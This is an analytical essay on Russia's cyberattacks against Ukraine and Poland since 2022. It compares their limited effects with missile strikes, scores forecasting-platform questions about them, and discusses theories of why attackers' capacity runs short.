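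Sandworm did not need specially built malware like Industroyer for this. Mandiant's investigators thought the group might have developed the part of the attack aimed at the control system in as little as two months. Two days after the attack, Sandworm ran a wiper on the company's office computers but not on the control system, so some evidence survived. The investigators suspected that different teams had failed to coordinate.

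The outage lasted between 90 minutes and two hours, Tomlinson reports in *Cyber attackers shut off power in Ukraine again*. Mandiant has not said which city or how many substations lost power. The attack coincided with the start of several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, including in the same city, but Mandiant lacked the evidence to say whether the timing was deliberate. Chris Sistrunk, a technical leader at Mandiant, told Tomlinson that the rockets and bombs had damaged substation equipment that engineers could not restore right away. Mandiant's chief analyst, John Hultquist, saw little evidence that the cyberattack had a practical military purpose and thought the hackers wanted a psychological effect, according to SC Media's *Ukraine’s power grid targeted by Sandworm hackers last year*.

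The public learned of this blackout 13 months after it happened, so there may be others that are still unknown. Bateman assumes that undiscovered attacks exist but are not vastly more effective than the known ones. That assumption is reasonable for attacks that cut off a large city, because too many people would have noticed. But a two-hour outage during a week of missile strikes is easy to miss.

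### Attacks after 2022

On 12 December 2023 hackers disabled Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, with about 24 million mobile subscribers. Customers could not make calls or use mobile internet, and air-raid warnings failed in some places. The company began restoring service the next day and finished on 20 December. Its parent company, VEON, expected to lose about $95 million in revenue, mainly from compensating customers. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the hackers had been in Kyivstar's systems since at least May 2023 and had wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers. Vitiuk blamed Sandworm and said the attack had no great effect on the army because the army did not rely on ordinary mobile networks.

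The following month an attack cut off heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv for almost two days during freezing weather. The industrial security firm Dragos reported that hackers had sent commands to the heating company's controllers, which then took false readings. Dragos did not attribute the attack to a known group.

On 19 December 2024, an attack that Ukraine blamed on Russia took down the Ministry of Justice's registers of property, companies, births and marriages. Many property sales and other official transactions had to wait, and the ministry needed about a month to restore all the registers. On 23 March 2025, another attack stopped the national railway's online ticket sales. Passengers queued at stations until a backup system went online about four days later, but the trains kept running.

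The December 2025 attack on Poland targeted about 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. Poland's computer emergency response team found that grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating power and nobody lost heat. The Polish team linked the attack to hackers associated with the FSB, while ESET blamed Sandworm.

| Attack | What people lost | For how long |
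|---|---|---|
| Viasat, February 2022 | Broadband for several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere | Hours to more than two weeks |
| Ukrtelecom, March 2022 | Most of the company's service | About a day |
| Regional power utility, April 2022 | Nothing; the hackers aimed to cut off 1.5 to 2 million people | No outage |
| Substations, October 2022 | Electricity in part of one city; number of people unknown | 90 minutes to two hours |
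| Kyivstar, December 2023 | Mobile service for about 24 million subscribers | One to eight days |
| Lviv heating, January 2024 | Heating in more than 600 apartment buildings | Almost two days |
| State registers, December 2024 | Access to official records across the country | Up to a month |
| Railway, March 2025 | Online ticket sales | About four days |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | No electricity or heat; operators lost contact with about 30 sites | No outage |

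### Compared with missiles

On 4 November 2022, Zelensky said that recent Russian strikes on the power system had left 4.5 million people without electricity. If Sandworm's April attack had worked perfectly, it would have cut off between a third and a half as many. Blackouts caused by missiles and shells lasted from hours to weeks, partly because a destroyed transformer has to be replaced, whereas engineers can close a breaker by hand after a cyberattack opens it. Schulze and Kerttunen estimated that bombing had shut down more than 40% of Ukraine's grid.

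The gap is just as wide for other targets. Bateman estimates that physical weapons did at least a hundred times as much damage as cyberattacks did to almost every type of target. In the first four months, Russia carried out 3,654 missile strikes and about 50 destructive cyberattacks, and Bateman judges that the average missile strike was also more militarily useful to Russia than the average cyberattack. By July, Russia was firing about 20,000 artillery rounds a day. No publicly known cyberattack has disabled a Ukrainian weapon in the field.

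The attack on Kyivstar fits this pattern less well. The company's 24 million subscribers far outnumber the people who lost power on that November day, and no single missile could have shut down a whole mobile network. But many customers could switch to another operator or use Wi-Fi, and losing a phone signal for a few days is less dangerous than losing electricity and heating in winter.

Cyberattacks might also have made Russia's missiles more effective. Microsoft found that hackers and the army had several times targeted the same places within days of each other, though it could not tell whether they had coordinated. In March 2022, for example, hackers were moving through a nuclear power company's network the day before Russian troops seized the company's largest plant. They also broke into a government network in Vinnytsia two days before missiles hit the city's airport. Bateman objects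 that neither intrusion seems to have disabled anything, so at most the hackers were gathering intelligence for the strikes.

Bateman considers Dnipro the best example after the first day. On 11 March 2022, a destructive cyberattack hit a local government agency just as the city came under its first major air strikes. The strikes landed near a preschool and an apartment building, hit a shoe factory and killed one person. In the best case for Russia, Bateman reasons, the agency lost data that its emergency services needed, which delayed them and contributed to the death. Even then, Russia would have gained nothing strategically, because the ground assault on Dnipro that the strikes may have been preparing for never came.

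### Activity and effect

Experts who accept most of these facts still disagree about whether Russia's cyber campaign mattered. In April 2022 two NATO intelligence officials, David Cattler and Daniel Black, published "The Myth of the Missing Cyberwar" in Foreign Affairs. They wrote that on the day of the invasion Russia successfully used more destructive malware than the world's other cyber powers combined typically use in a year. They thought the targets, which included military command centres, emergency services and border posts, suited a plan to spread confusion and win quickly. They concluded that cyber operations had been Russia's "biggest military success to date". In their view, sceptics missed this because they were looking for a decisive blow, which no branch of any military delivers by itself.

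James Lewis, in CSIS's *Cyber War and Ukraine*, asked instead whether the attacks had brought Russia any closer to occupying Ukraine and removing its elected government. By that test even the Viasat attack failed, and Lewis called cyberattacks "overrated". Alperovitch, who had expected cyber to play only a supporting role, described the same attack as "perhaps the most strategically impactful cyber operation in wartime history". These judgements conflict less than they seem to because, as Bateman points out, so few states have used destructive cyberattacks in wartime that an operation could have the most strategic impact so far without having achieved much.

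Microsoft has emphasized both the severity of Russia's cyberattacks and their failure. In April 2022 it called the campaign "destructive and relentless" but said it could not assess the strategic impact. In June it complained that many reports underestimated how widespread and sophisticated the attacks were, yet concluded that they had "failed strategically in disabling Ukraine's defenses".

Kerr explains how both camps can be right. Those who stressed the scale of the attacks mostly worked for governments, armed forces or security companies, so they saw the intrusions and the enormous effort to stop them. The sceptics were mostly outside analysts, who looked at whether Ukraine's army could still fight and its government could still function. The first group counts a wiper that defenders block as an attack, but the second never hears of it. Kerr adds that some pre-war assessments went wrong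 by assuming that a lot of hacking would have a large strategic effect.

This explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Cattler and Black made claims about military success as well as activity, and the evidence for military success is thin. They relied partly on Zhora's first statement about Viasat, which he later took back. They also predicted that Russia would probably abandon restraint as the war dragged on, but Microsoft and Mandiant recorded fewer destructive attacks over the next six months.

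Lewis's test, by contrast, is too strict for any single operation. Bateman notes that Russia's failure to take Kyiv doesn't show that the Viasat hack was useless, since an army can lose a battle in which some of its weapons worked well. A fairer test is what an attack stopped Ukraine from doing, and for how long. By that test, the Viasat hack may have mattered for some days around Kyiv, and the wipers of the first week may have added to the confusion. No other attack in 2022 seems to have kept Ukraine from doing anything important for more than a day or two.

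In a later and harsher judgement, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that a decade of Russian cyberattacks, mostly on civilian infrastructure, had achieved no discernible battlefield or political objective and had backfired.

### Early or wrong?

In the war's second year, CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* found that Russia had still not launched an all-out cyberwar on Ukraine or its Western backers. Kerr warned in November 2023 that early failures did not mean Russian cyberattacks would keep failing. The attack on Kyivstar came the next month. One could therefore argue that the people who expected Russia to knock out Ukraine's communications were wrong only about the date.

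This argument has some merit for communications. The attack on Kyivstar showed that Russian hackers could shut down a network used by more than half the country, as the war games of early 2022 had assumed. But the war games placed the attack at the start of the invasion, when losing phone service across the country might have hindered the defence of Kyiv. The Kyivstar attack came almost two years later, in December 2023. The army had other ways to communicate, no major Russian offensive depended on the outage, and customers had service back within about a week. The hackers had also been inside the network for at least seven months, so the attack does not show that Russia could have done the same on 24 February 2022.

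The forecasts about electricity look worse. Sandworm's one known wartime blackout lasted two hours at most, which was shorter than the 2015 blackout. Missiles caused the vast blackouts people had feared, so a forecaster who predicted only that Ukraine would lose electricity would have been right, but for the wrong reason.

Some sceptics were also partly wrong. Alperovitch had predicted that there would be no significant cyberattack on the grid after the first hours of the war, but six weeks in, Sandworm tried to black out as many as 2 million people. His forecast was right if it meant successful attacks, but wrong if it included attempts. Maschmeyer and Kostyuk expected the main danger to be malware that spread beyond its target. The Viasat attack did affect Germany and France, but Microsoft had seen no self-spreading wiper like NotPetya by June 2022.

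The strategic forecasts have held up worst over time. None of the later attacks forced Ukraine to make a concession or changed the course of the fighting. The predictions of "shock and awe" had a deadline in practice, so they can't be defended as merely early, the way a forecast without a deadline can. They described how Russia would use cyberattacks to help break Ukraine at the start of an invasion, and by April 2022 Russian troops had withdrawn from around Kyiv.

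## How did forecasters who gave probabilities do?

On forecasting platforms, volunteers give probabilities for questions that have a deadline and written rules, called resolution criteria, for deciding whether the answer is yes or no. The platform combines their forecasts into a crowd forecast and scores it once the answer is known. After the invasion, three platforms posted questions about Russian cyberattacks. Their crowds mostly expected little to happen, and they were right on the questions with a settled answer. But none of the questions tested the main pre-war forecast, and one apparently correct forecast may turn out to be badly wrong.

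### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 30% to an event that does not happen scores 0.3² = 0.09, and someone who gives it 1% scores 0.0001. If the event does happen, the first person scores 0.49 and the second 0.98. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

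A low score on a single question is weak evidence of skill. Somebody who answered 0% to every frightening question about Russian hackers in 2022 would have had a nearly perfect record without knowing anything about Russia. A forecast of 1% made on 30 December shows no foresight either, because by then the year has almost passed without an attack.

### Attacks on Western countries

The largest of these questions, Metaculus' *Will critical US infrastructure be successfully attacked by Russian cyberattacks before 2023?* (2022), opened on 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion, and drew 440 forecasters. A companion question, Metaculus' *Will critical EU or UK infrastructure be successfully attacked by Russian cyberattacks*, drew 378. The final crowd forecast was 1% on both questions, and both resolved No.

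The crowds had been much less certain earlier in the year. Metaculus publishes a "baseline score" for each crowd, which is the average over the question's life of 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the crowd gave to the correct answer at each moment. A 50% forecast scores 0, and certainty in the correct answer scores 100. A crowd that had said 1% all year would have scored about 99, but these crowds scored 59.6 for the United States and 50.2 for the EU and UK.

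A crowd would get those scores by staying at about 24% and 29% throughout. It could also get the score on the US question by staying at 50% for four months and then dropping to 1% for the other six. The real forecast probably declined more gradually. These figures are approximate because they assume that Metaculus had a crowd forecast for the whole period. On the US question, the constant forecast gives an average Brier score of about 0.06 and the sudden drop gives about 0.10, both far worse than the 0.0001 for the final forecast.

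A probability of one in four was defensible at the time. A month into the war, US officials warned that Russia might be about to attack American critical infrastructure. President Joe Biden called cyberattacks one of the tools Putin was "most likely to use", according to Brookings' *White House warns of possible Russian cyberattack*. But CSIS's *Russia and the Threat of Massive Cyberattack* argued that Russia would gain nothing from hitting the United States that it could not get by attacking Ukraine, and would risk unacceptable retaliation. In March CNN consulted nearly 20 experts, who broadly thought a catastrophic attack on the United States was possible but unlikely. That could describe a forecast of 24% as well as one of 2%, so we can't tell whether these experts were more accurate than the crowd.

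On the day the US question opened, Metaculus also asked which systems the attackers would hit, in *If there is a successful Russian cyberattack on US infrastructure in 2022* (2022). There, 276 people gave probabilities for communications, banking and the electrical grid. Metaculus resolved all three as "Ambiguous", almost certainly because there was no successful attack to classify. Planners would like to know which systems are most at risk, but forecasts that assume an attack can be scored only if one happens.

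Good Judgment Open's *Between 4 March 2022 and 4 September 2022, will a NATO member* (2022) had a much stricter condition for Yes. A NATO government had to accuse Russia of a cyberattack on its own country that had killed at least five people. The question resolved No. The 170 forecasters' final probability was 3.85%, which gives a Brier score of about 0.0015. Even 3.85% looks too high, since the attack, the deaths and the accusation would all have had to happen in the last hours. Some participants had probably not lowered their earlier forecasts.

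### How a count of attacks on Ukraine came to zero

Only one of the questions was about Ukraine. Metaculus' *How many cyberattacks on Ukrainian infrastructure will be conducted by Russian-based hackers* (2022) covered 1 March to 1 June 2022 and had 37 forecasters. Their median forecast was about 0.7 attacks, and they gave a 25% chance of more than two and a 1% chance of more than ten. Metaculus resolved the question at 0.

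Taken literally, the answer of zero is wrong. An attack disrupted the internet provider Triolan on 9 March, and another knocked out most of Ukrtelecom's service later that month. By Microsoft's count, hackers were destroying data at about three Ukrainian organisations a week. The zero makes sense only if the rules, or the person applying them, excluded nearly all of these attacks.

That could have happened in several ways. To attribute an attack to "Russian-based hackers", somebody has to establish where the hackers were, and investigators can rarely do that within weeks. A high threshold for damage might exclude the Ukrtelecom outage, which lasted about a day and was partly the company's own doing. Sandworm's attempt on the power grid in April would not count if the attack had to succeed.

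The forecasters seem to have expected a strict reading of the question. It opened on 15 March, six days after the attack on Triolan and two weeks into the period it covered. Anyone who knew of that attack and thought it counted should have forecast at least one, yet the crowd put more than half of its probability below one. These 37 people therefore did well at predicting how Metaculus would resolve the question, but that is poor evidence that they foresaw how many cyberattacks Ukraine would suffer.

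### The turbine in Poland

In October 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a platform run by the American research organisation RAND, opened a question about physical damage in NATO countries, *In the next 18 months, will a Russian government cyber attack occur* (2024). A Yes required an attack on energy or transport infrastructure with a "kinetic effect", by which RAND meant physical harm caused by the cyberattack itself. Each forecast covered the 18 months after it was made.

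In early April 2025 the crowd gave a probability of 10% and one participant gave 90%, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025). The crowd's forecast had fallen to about 7% in the Initiative's October figures and was 6% on 19 December. The question closed on 1 January 2026.

Hackers attacked Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025, three days before the question closed and within the 18-month window of every forecast made up to then. At first the attack looked like another No. CircleID's *Why the Blackout Never Happened* reported that the Polish government said it had stopped the operation in real time, with no damage or disruption.

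A month later, Poland's computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, gave a different account. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) described how the attackers had damaged the firmware of controllers at wind and solar sites, which is why grid operators lost contact with them. In August, its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that hackers had also attacked a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The hackers shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. They got in through a private section of a mobile network, where a faulty configuration let any connected device communicate with any other. The staff responded quickly, the outage was short and nobody lost heating.

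The case for Yes seems stronger. RAND's criteria list "damage to equipment, shutdowns or other impacts to power grids" among the effects that count, and the list of examples is explicitly broad. The attackers stopped the turbine and disabled industrial equipment at more than 30 sites. The case for No is that the question's title specifies "physical damage or human casualties", firmware is software, and a turbine that stops and starts again may be unharmed. "Shutdowns" could also refer only to power grids.

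The dispute over whether the FSB or the GRU was behind the attack matters less, because both agencies are part of the Russian state and the criteria do not require investigators to agree on which one was responsible.

RAND had still not resolved the question on 2 February 2026. The crowd's record depends almost entirely on that decision:

| Date | Crowd forecast | Brier score if No | Brier score if Yes |
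|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2025 | 10% | 0.010 | 0.81 |
| 1 October 2025 | 7% | 0.005 | 0.86 |
| 19 December 2025 | 6% | 0.004 | 0.88 |

In December 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative forecasters had already discussed an attack that nearly met the question's criteria. A new US indictment covered a November 2024 attack on a Los Angeles meat-processing plant. By their account of the charges, a hacking group founded, funded and directed by the GRU had spoiled thousands of pounds of meat and caused an ammonia leak. The date and physical effect fitted the question, but the target had to be in energy or transport, not food processing. The alleged link to the GRU had taken about a year to become widely known, and one forecaster wondered whether the site might have to resolve such questions retroactively.

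When a forecasting question about cyberattacks resolves No, that answer is often provisional, because attacks can stay secret for months. Mandiant disclosed the cyberattack behind a blackout in Ukraine in October 2022 only after 13 months, and the public learned of the Polish turbine incident after seven. A platform that settles its questions within days of the deadline will miss some attacks, which will make forecasters who gave low probabilities look more accurate than they were.

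### Crowds and named experts

Before 24 February 2022, nobody seems to have asked forecasters on any platform whether cyberattacks would black out Ukraine or cut its communications during an invasion. The first Metaculus questions about cyberattacks opened after forecasters had seen two days of war without a blackout caused by a cyberattack. On 28 February the blog Astral Codex Ten reviewed the main forecasting questions about the war. They covered the fall of cities, Putin's hold on power and the risk of a third world war, but not cyberattacks.

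The crowd's forecast about Kyiv is the best clue to what it would have predicted about cyberattacks. Metaculus put the chance that Russia would take the city by 1 April as high as 90% on the first day of the invasion, 69% on 28 February and 14% two weeks later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022). The city did not fall, so the Brier scores for those forecasts were 0.81, 0.48 and 0.02, where lower is better. The crowd, like many experts, had badly overestimated the Russian army, but it corrected itself quickly once it saw the fighting. It might well have overestimated Russia's hackers too if asked in January.

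The experts gave no probabilities for cyberattacks, so their predictions cannot be scored. The day after the invasion, the Carnegie Endowment published an article urging readers to think in probabilities and not be "seduced by the false certainty of predictions". It also observed that most experts were playing down the idea that cyberattacks would be decisive. Maschmeyer and Kostyuk had called a cyber strike big enough to replace military force a "vanishingly small" possibility. If they meant 1%, they would have scored very well, but no crowd answered the same question, so their score could not be compared with a crowd's.

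Alperovitch gave a 95% probability to the invasion, not to cyberattacks. Russia invaded later than he had forecast, so his Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.90 if the deadline counts and 0.0025 if it does not. Astral Codex Ten graded commentators on their forecasts about the war, gave him a B+ and judged him the best on its list.

Research on forecasting does not settle the matter either. Sempere (2022), in *Forecasting Newsletter*, summarised a review of the widely repeated claim that superforecasters (people with outstanding records on such platforms) are 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts. The review found the claim unjustified because most past studies had not compared the two groups on equal terms.

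On both Metaculus questions about the West, the combined forecast was more accurate than the average participant's. The scores can't show whether an average probability of roughly 25% was too high. An event with a 25% chance of happening fails to happen three times out of four, and the two questions were hardly independent, since a Russia willing to attack American infrastructure would probably have been willing to attack Europe's too.

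## Was Russia's capability overestimated?

Forecasters can overestimate an attacker's capability, meaning the most damaging single attack it can carry out given time to prepare. They can also overestimate its capacity, meaning how many such attacks it can carry out and replace per week or month. The "shock and awe" predictions required both to be high, because Russia would have had to shut down important systems in many places at once and keep them down.

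Forecasters seem to have overestimated Russia's capacity to sustain cyberattacks much more than its capability to carry them out. Its hackers disabled a satellite network on the first day and a national mobile operator later, but they never came close to blacking out the country and could not keep up the pace of the opening week. Maschmeyer's theory of cyber operations, published a few months before the invasion, helps explain why.

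### The subversive trilemma

An army can destroy a power station with its own weapons, but a hacker has to make the station's own equipment do the damage, by secretly exploiting weaknesses in a system somebody else designed. Maschmeyer calls this subversion and compares hackers to spies who take a job in a factory to sabotage it. A hacker has to find a suitable weakness, exploit it unnoticed, gain control of the part of the system that matters and keep that control until the attack. If the victim notices before then, they can close the weakness, and the hacker's work is lost.

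This limits the speed of an operation, which Maschmeyer measures from the start of preparations until it takes effect. Hackers may need months to learn how a system works. If a trick fails, a spy can still blackmail an employee or force a door, but a hacker cannot use force on a program.

It also limits intensity, which combines how badly an attack harms each target and how many targets it reaches. Hackers can affect only what computers control, and every extra system they enter makes detection more likely.

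Finally, hackers have limited control over both the system and the consequences of the attack. They control only the parts of the system they have understood, and the rest may react in ways they did not expect. Robert Morris designed his 1988 worm to map the early internet harmlessly, but it spread so aggressively that it disrupted much of the network.

Maschmeyer calls this a trilemma because improving an attack's speed, intensity or control tends to worsen the other two. Hackers in a hurry do less reconnaissance, so they make more mistakes and reach fewer sensitive systems. A more intense attack needs longer preparation or carries a greater risk of discovery and accidents. Containing an attack takes extra work and limits the number of victims. An attacker can maximise at most two of the three. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, was both powerful and carefully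 aimed, but it took about five years to develop. It still spread far beyond the plant, and a Belarusian antivirus company found it. Maschmeyer thinks only exceptionally skilled and lucky hackers could escape the trade-off.

### How the attacks of 2014 to 2017 fit

| Attack | Preparation | What the hackers attempted | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Disable one institution's computers | They overlooked the backups |
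| Blackout, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power at three companies | All three companies had found the intrusion months earlier but had not acted on it |
| Kyiv substation, 2016 | 31 months | Cut power and possibly wreck equipment | The attack on the relays failed |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Wipe computers across the economy | It spread to about 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Lock the data of selected victims | It stayed contained, at about 200 targets |

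NotPetya and BadRabbit are the best comparison, because Sandworm used much of the same code for both. It spent twice as long on BadRabbit and gained control over the spread, but hit a tiny fraction as many victims as NotPetya had. Sandworm had even rehearsed for NotPetya in May 2017, when it sent a different program through the accounting company's update server that it later used for the attack. The rehearsal infected 134 victims, which was poor preparation for malware that would spread by itself through hundreds of thousands of machines.

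The two blackouts support the theory less clearly. Maschmeyer counts the 31 months for the Kyiv attack from May 2014, when Sandworm sent the emails that led to the 2015 blackout. If we count only the year between the two blackouts, Sandworm prepared the more ambitious attack in less time. Maschmeyer also rates the Kyiv attack as more intense because of what the malware might have done, although the blackout itself was much shorter. Experience may therefore let hackers become both faster and more ambitious. This is compatible with the theory, which describes trade-offs with all else equal, but forecasters cannot treat the limits as fixed. Maschmeyer also acknowledges that none of the five cases tested his prediction that speed alone makes an attack both weaker and harder to control.

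The October 2022 blackout happened after he published the theory, and it fits the theory. Sandworm may have developed the key part of the attack quickly, and the outage was short and local.

### Hacking and fighting, 2014 to 2016

Hackers who support an army also have to strike at the right time. The statistical tests that Maschmeyer and Kostyuk cited before the invasion came from a study of this problem, *Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov, 2017). It examined whether cyberattacks changed the fighting in eastern Ukraine, or the reverse.

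They collected 1,841 cyberattacks from August 2013 to February 2016 and 26,289 violent incidents from February 2014 to February 2016. They found the cyberattacks through news reports, hackers' own claims and data on internet traffic. They kept only events that more than one source had reported, then made four series of daily counts, one for each side's cyberattacks and one for each side's violent incidents. Their main analysis covered the heaviest fighting, from May 2014 to February 2015.

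They used vector autoregression, which predicts each day's figure in each series from recent figures in all four. They also allowed for elections, ceasefires and holidays. If hackers had been preparing the way for offensives, hacking should have helped to predict violence over the following days, and if they had been reacting to offensives, violence should have helped to predict hacking.

Violence by each side helped to predict violence by the other. After a surge in rebel attacks, for instance, government attacks rose and peaked about two days later. Kostyuk and Zhukov found no link at the usual 5% significance level in any of ten similar tests that involved cyberattacks. Surges in hacking accounted for at most 2% of the variation in either side's violence. The two groups of hackers did not seem to respond to each other either. Some extra tests over a longer period showed links between hacking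 and violence, but Kostyuk and Zhukov judged that their overall result still held. They found a similar pattern in Syria's civil war, using data on 682 cyberattacks and 9,282 violent incidents.

Kostyuk and Zhukov's study is weaker evidence about Russia's best hackers than people often assume. One group of pro-Ukrainian volunteers carried out 76% of the cyberattacks in the study, and Russian state-sponsored groups carried out only 13%. Most of the attacks were minor, such as denial-of-service attacks and hacked security cameras. Kostyuk and Zhukov left out BlackEnergy, the malware family behind the 2015 blackout, because its activity did not vary from day to day. They also measured violence by the number of incidents, so they would have missed a cyberattack that helped one side win a battle without changing that number.

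The study is better evidence that hackers are hard to coordinate with troops. The volunteers' leader said he had offered to cooperate with Ukraine's security service, without success. A lack of government ties is a weaker explanation for the Russian side, since the Kremlin had long cultivated ties with hackers. Russia had also timed its hacking better in Georgia in 2008. According to Kostyuk and Gartzke, hackers took down or defaced Georgian government websites weeks before the invasion and controlled key parts of the country's internet servers during the five-day war. Kostyuk and Zhukov could not test that case because the war was too short. They compared the hackers of 2014 to aircraft in the First World War, which armies used mainly for reconnaissance, and warned that bombers had become devastating 25 years later.

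### Capacity as a stock and a flow

The trilemma describes a single attack, but an attacker in a war needs many. It draws on a stock of prepared accesses and tools, which it replenishes with a flow of new ones. Unlike an artillery shell, which can be fired at any target, an access works against only one organisation or network, and a destructive attack usually reveals the access. Matthias Schulze and Mika Kerttunen of SWP also note that malware often takes weeks or months to develop and test, and that a single software update by the defender can make it useless.

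The numbers in this example are invented. An attacker starts a war with 36 prepared accesses and can prepare one more each week. It uses one access per attack. It launches 20 attacks in the first week to support the invasion, and then four a week for as long as it can.

| Week | Accesses at the start | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 20 |
| 2 | 17 | 4 |
| 3 | 14 | 4 |
| 4 | 11 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 |
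| 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 and later | 1 | 1 |

The size of the first strike depends on how many accesses the attacker has stockpiled, but the long-run rate of attacks depends only on how quickly it gains new ones. An attacker with 72 accesses could launch 40 attacks in the first week and would still end up at one a week. It could also stop for ten weeks and then attack ten organisations at once, if nobody had found the accesses by then. Bateman suggests that armed forces with limited cyber capacity may have to fight in waves like this.

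Russia's real attacks followed a similar curve, from a burst in the first week down to about one a week by mid-April. The resemblance is weak evidence by itself, since anyone can choose numbers that produce it. Better defences or new orders from Moscow could also have caused the decline. In the example, attacks then continue at one a week, but Microsoft saw almost none in August and September and a small rise in October. Russia may have been saving up accesses, preparing fewer of them, or using them to spy.

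### Signs of exhaustion

The tools are more direct evidence that Russia was running short. Microsoft found four new destructive programs in the first week of the war but none between early April and late June. Mandiant, counting separately, found no new ones from May to October. It also reported that the hackers had turned to quicker, cruder methods and were making more mistakes. In October, Zhora, the Ukrainian cybersecurity official, described their attacks as opportunistic and said they had "no particular strategy".

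Russia's use of crude attacks does not prove that it had nothing better, because a simple wiper is sometimes good enough. Sandworm was still developing difficult attacks. By June 2022 it had broken into the power company it attacked that October, and it was working on a new way to open circuit breakers while the wiper attacks were dying down. It seems Sandworm could still prepare advanced attacks, but only a few at a time.

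Russia also divided its efforts. Between late February and June, 64% of the Russian hacking that Microsoft saw against known targets was aimed at networks in Ukraine, and the rest at networks elsewhere. Russian criminal hackers, whom many analysts had expected to act as a reserve force, mostly contributed simple denial-of-service attacks. Bateman considers 25 possible reasons why Russia's cyberattacks had so little military effect, and rates the small size of its cyber forces and their slow replacement of used capabilities as highly important. But he doubts that fixing either would have been enough, because even two or three times as many attacks might have made no real difference in a war against a country of 44 million people.

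### Coordination with the army

If attacks are scarce, their timing matters more. Russia timed its attacks well on the first day, when the Viasat hack and the wipers coincided with the invasion. Later examples of such timing are much weaker.

On 1 July 2022 the power company DTEK reported a failed cyberattack while Russian forces were firing on one of its power plants. Zhora said the two attacks were coordinated. But Russia shelled the plant several times that spring and summer, and nobody has shown that the hackers were targeting it. DTEK thought the hackers had singled out the company because its owner supported Ukraine. A more convincing case came on 1 March, when hackers attacked a major broadcaster and a missile hit a television tower in Kyiv. Microsoft acknowledged that even then the hackers and the army might have been pursuing the same goals independently.

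Microsoft also compared hacking with fighting across Ukraine's regions in the first six weeks of the war. Both were high or both were low in 15 regions, while in the other nine one was high and the other low. If a coin toss decided whether each region matched, 15 or more would match about 15% of the time. Bateman adds that the regions, which average more than 9,000 square miles, are too large for a match to mean much.

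New evidence has since strengthened one of Microsoft's claims. The company argued that Russia coordinated its October 2022 cyberattacks with its missile campaign against the power system. Bateman objected that none of the cyberattacks Microsoft cited seemed to have hit energy companies, but he could not have known that Sandworm had caused a blackout that month. The blackout coincided with the start of the missile strikes, though perhaps only by chance.

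Analysts disagree about why coordination was poor. Schulze and Kerttunen think secrecy left hackers as unprepared as the soldiers who did not know they were about to invade. Bateman doubts this mattered much, because hackers who had lacked time to prepare should have become more effective as the war went on, but their attacks peaked at the start. He puts more weight on the army's general difficulty in combining its forces, and on the role of the GRU, which runs spying, subversion and assassinations at a national level and was not designed to work closely with troops in battle. Better coordination would still have achieved little once destructive attacks had fallen to about one a week.

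### Later attacks and missing evidence

The attack on Kyivstar in December 2023 shows that Russian hackers could still do serious damage, even though their attacks had declined by the summer of 2022.

The Kyivstar attack also fits the view that Russia's capacity was limited, because the hackers had been inside the company's systems for at least seven months. The best-known attacks between December 2023 and March 2025 hit Kyivstar, the heating company in Lviv, the state registers and the railway. That is four in just over 15 months, or three without the Lviv attack, which Dragos did not attribute to a known group. If the public record is reasonably complete, Russia could manage a widely felt attack about once every four or five months.

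The public record of attacks may be incomplete. The CyberPeace Institute, which collects public reports of attacks affecting civilians, recorded no destructive attacks from April to October 2022, although Microsoft was finding about one a week for much of that time. Bateman notes that some sources had also begun to publish less by late 2022, which could make a decline look steeper than it was. But Microsoft saw the decline in its own data, Mandiant found a similar one by a different method, and Ukrainian officials described the same lull. Hidden attacks could raise the estimate of how many Russia carried out after the spring, but they are unlikely to change the finding that its attacks were most intense at the start.

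### Healey's objections to the trilemma

Healey, who had predicted before the war that it would open with cyberattacks, found the trilemma convincing as a description but doubted that it limits attackers as much as Maschmeyer thinks. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, pointed out that military commanders also have to balance speed, scale and control, as American bomber crews did over Germany. Maschmeyer (2022) replied three weeks later, in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, that a bomb is just as lethal when the victim knows it is coming. A hacker, by contrast, loses the weapon once the victim finds and closes the weakness, which is also why stocks of accesses are so perishable.

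Healey also wanted to add secrecy as a fourth variable, because attackers can choose how much of it they need. His example was Hafnium, a Chinese group that broke into more than 30,000 email servers and made little effort to hide. Maschmeyer replied that Hafnium was spying, which the theory does not cover, and that it had begun quietly and expanded only after a security company detected it. Microsoft soon fixed the weaknesses. The example still suggests that wartime attackers who expect to lose their access have good reason to use all of it at once.

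Healey's strongest point is that some attacks, such as NotPetya, reach thousands of victims through one weakness. They complicate any estimate of capacity, because an attacker who gains access once can hit thousands of targets. Maschmeyer answered that such attacks are the hardest to control, and asked what an attacker would gain from general mayhem. The Viasat hack supports both arguments, since a single operation reached a huge number of customers, most of them outside Ukraine.

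Healey and Maschmeyer also disagreed about the future. Healey expected insecure connected devices and AI to help attackers, whereas Maschmeyer thought technology might shift the trade-offs but was unlikely to eliminate them. Healey added that studying attacks one at a time can miss their cumulative effect, which Maschmeyer promised to examine in a book. That book, *Subversion*, goes back to Cold War covert operations and, according to a review by Ewbank (2025), argues that hackers face even tighter limits than traditional saboteurs.

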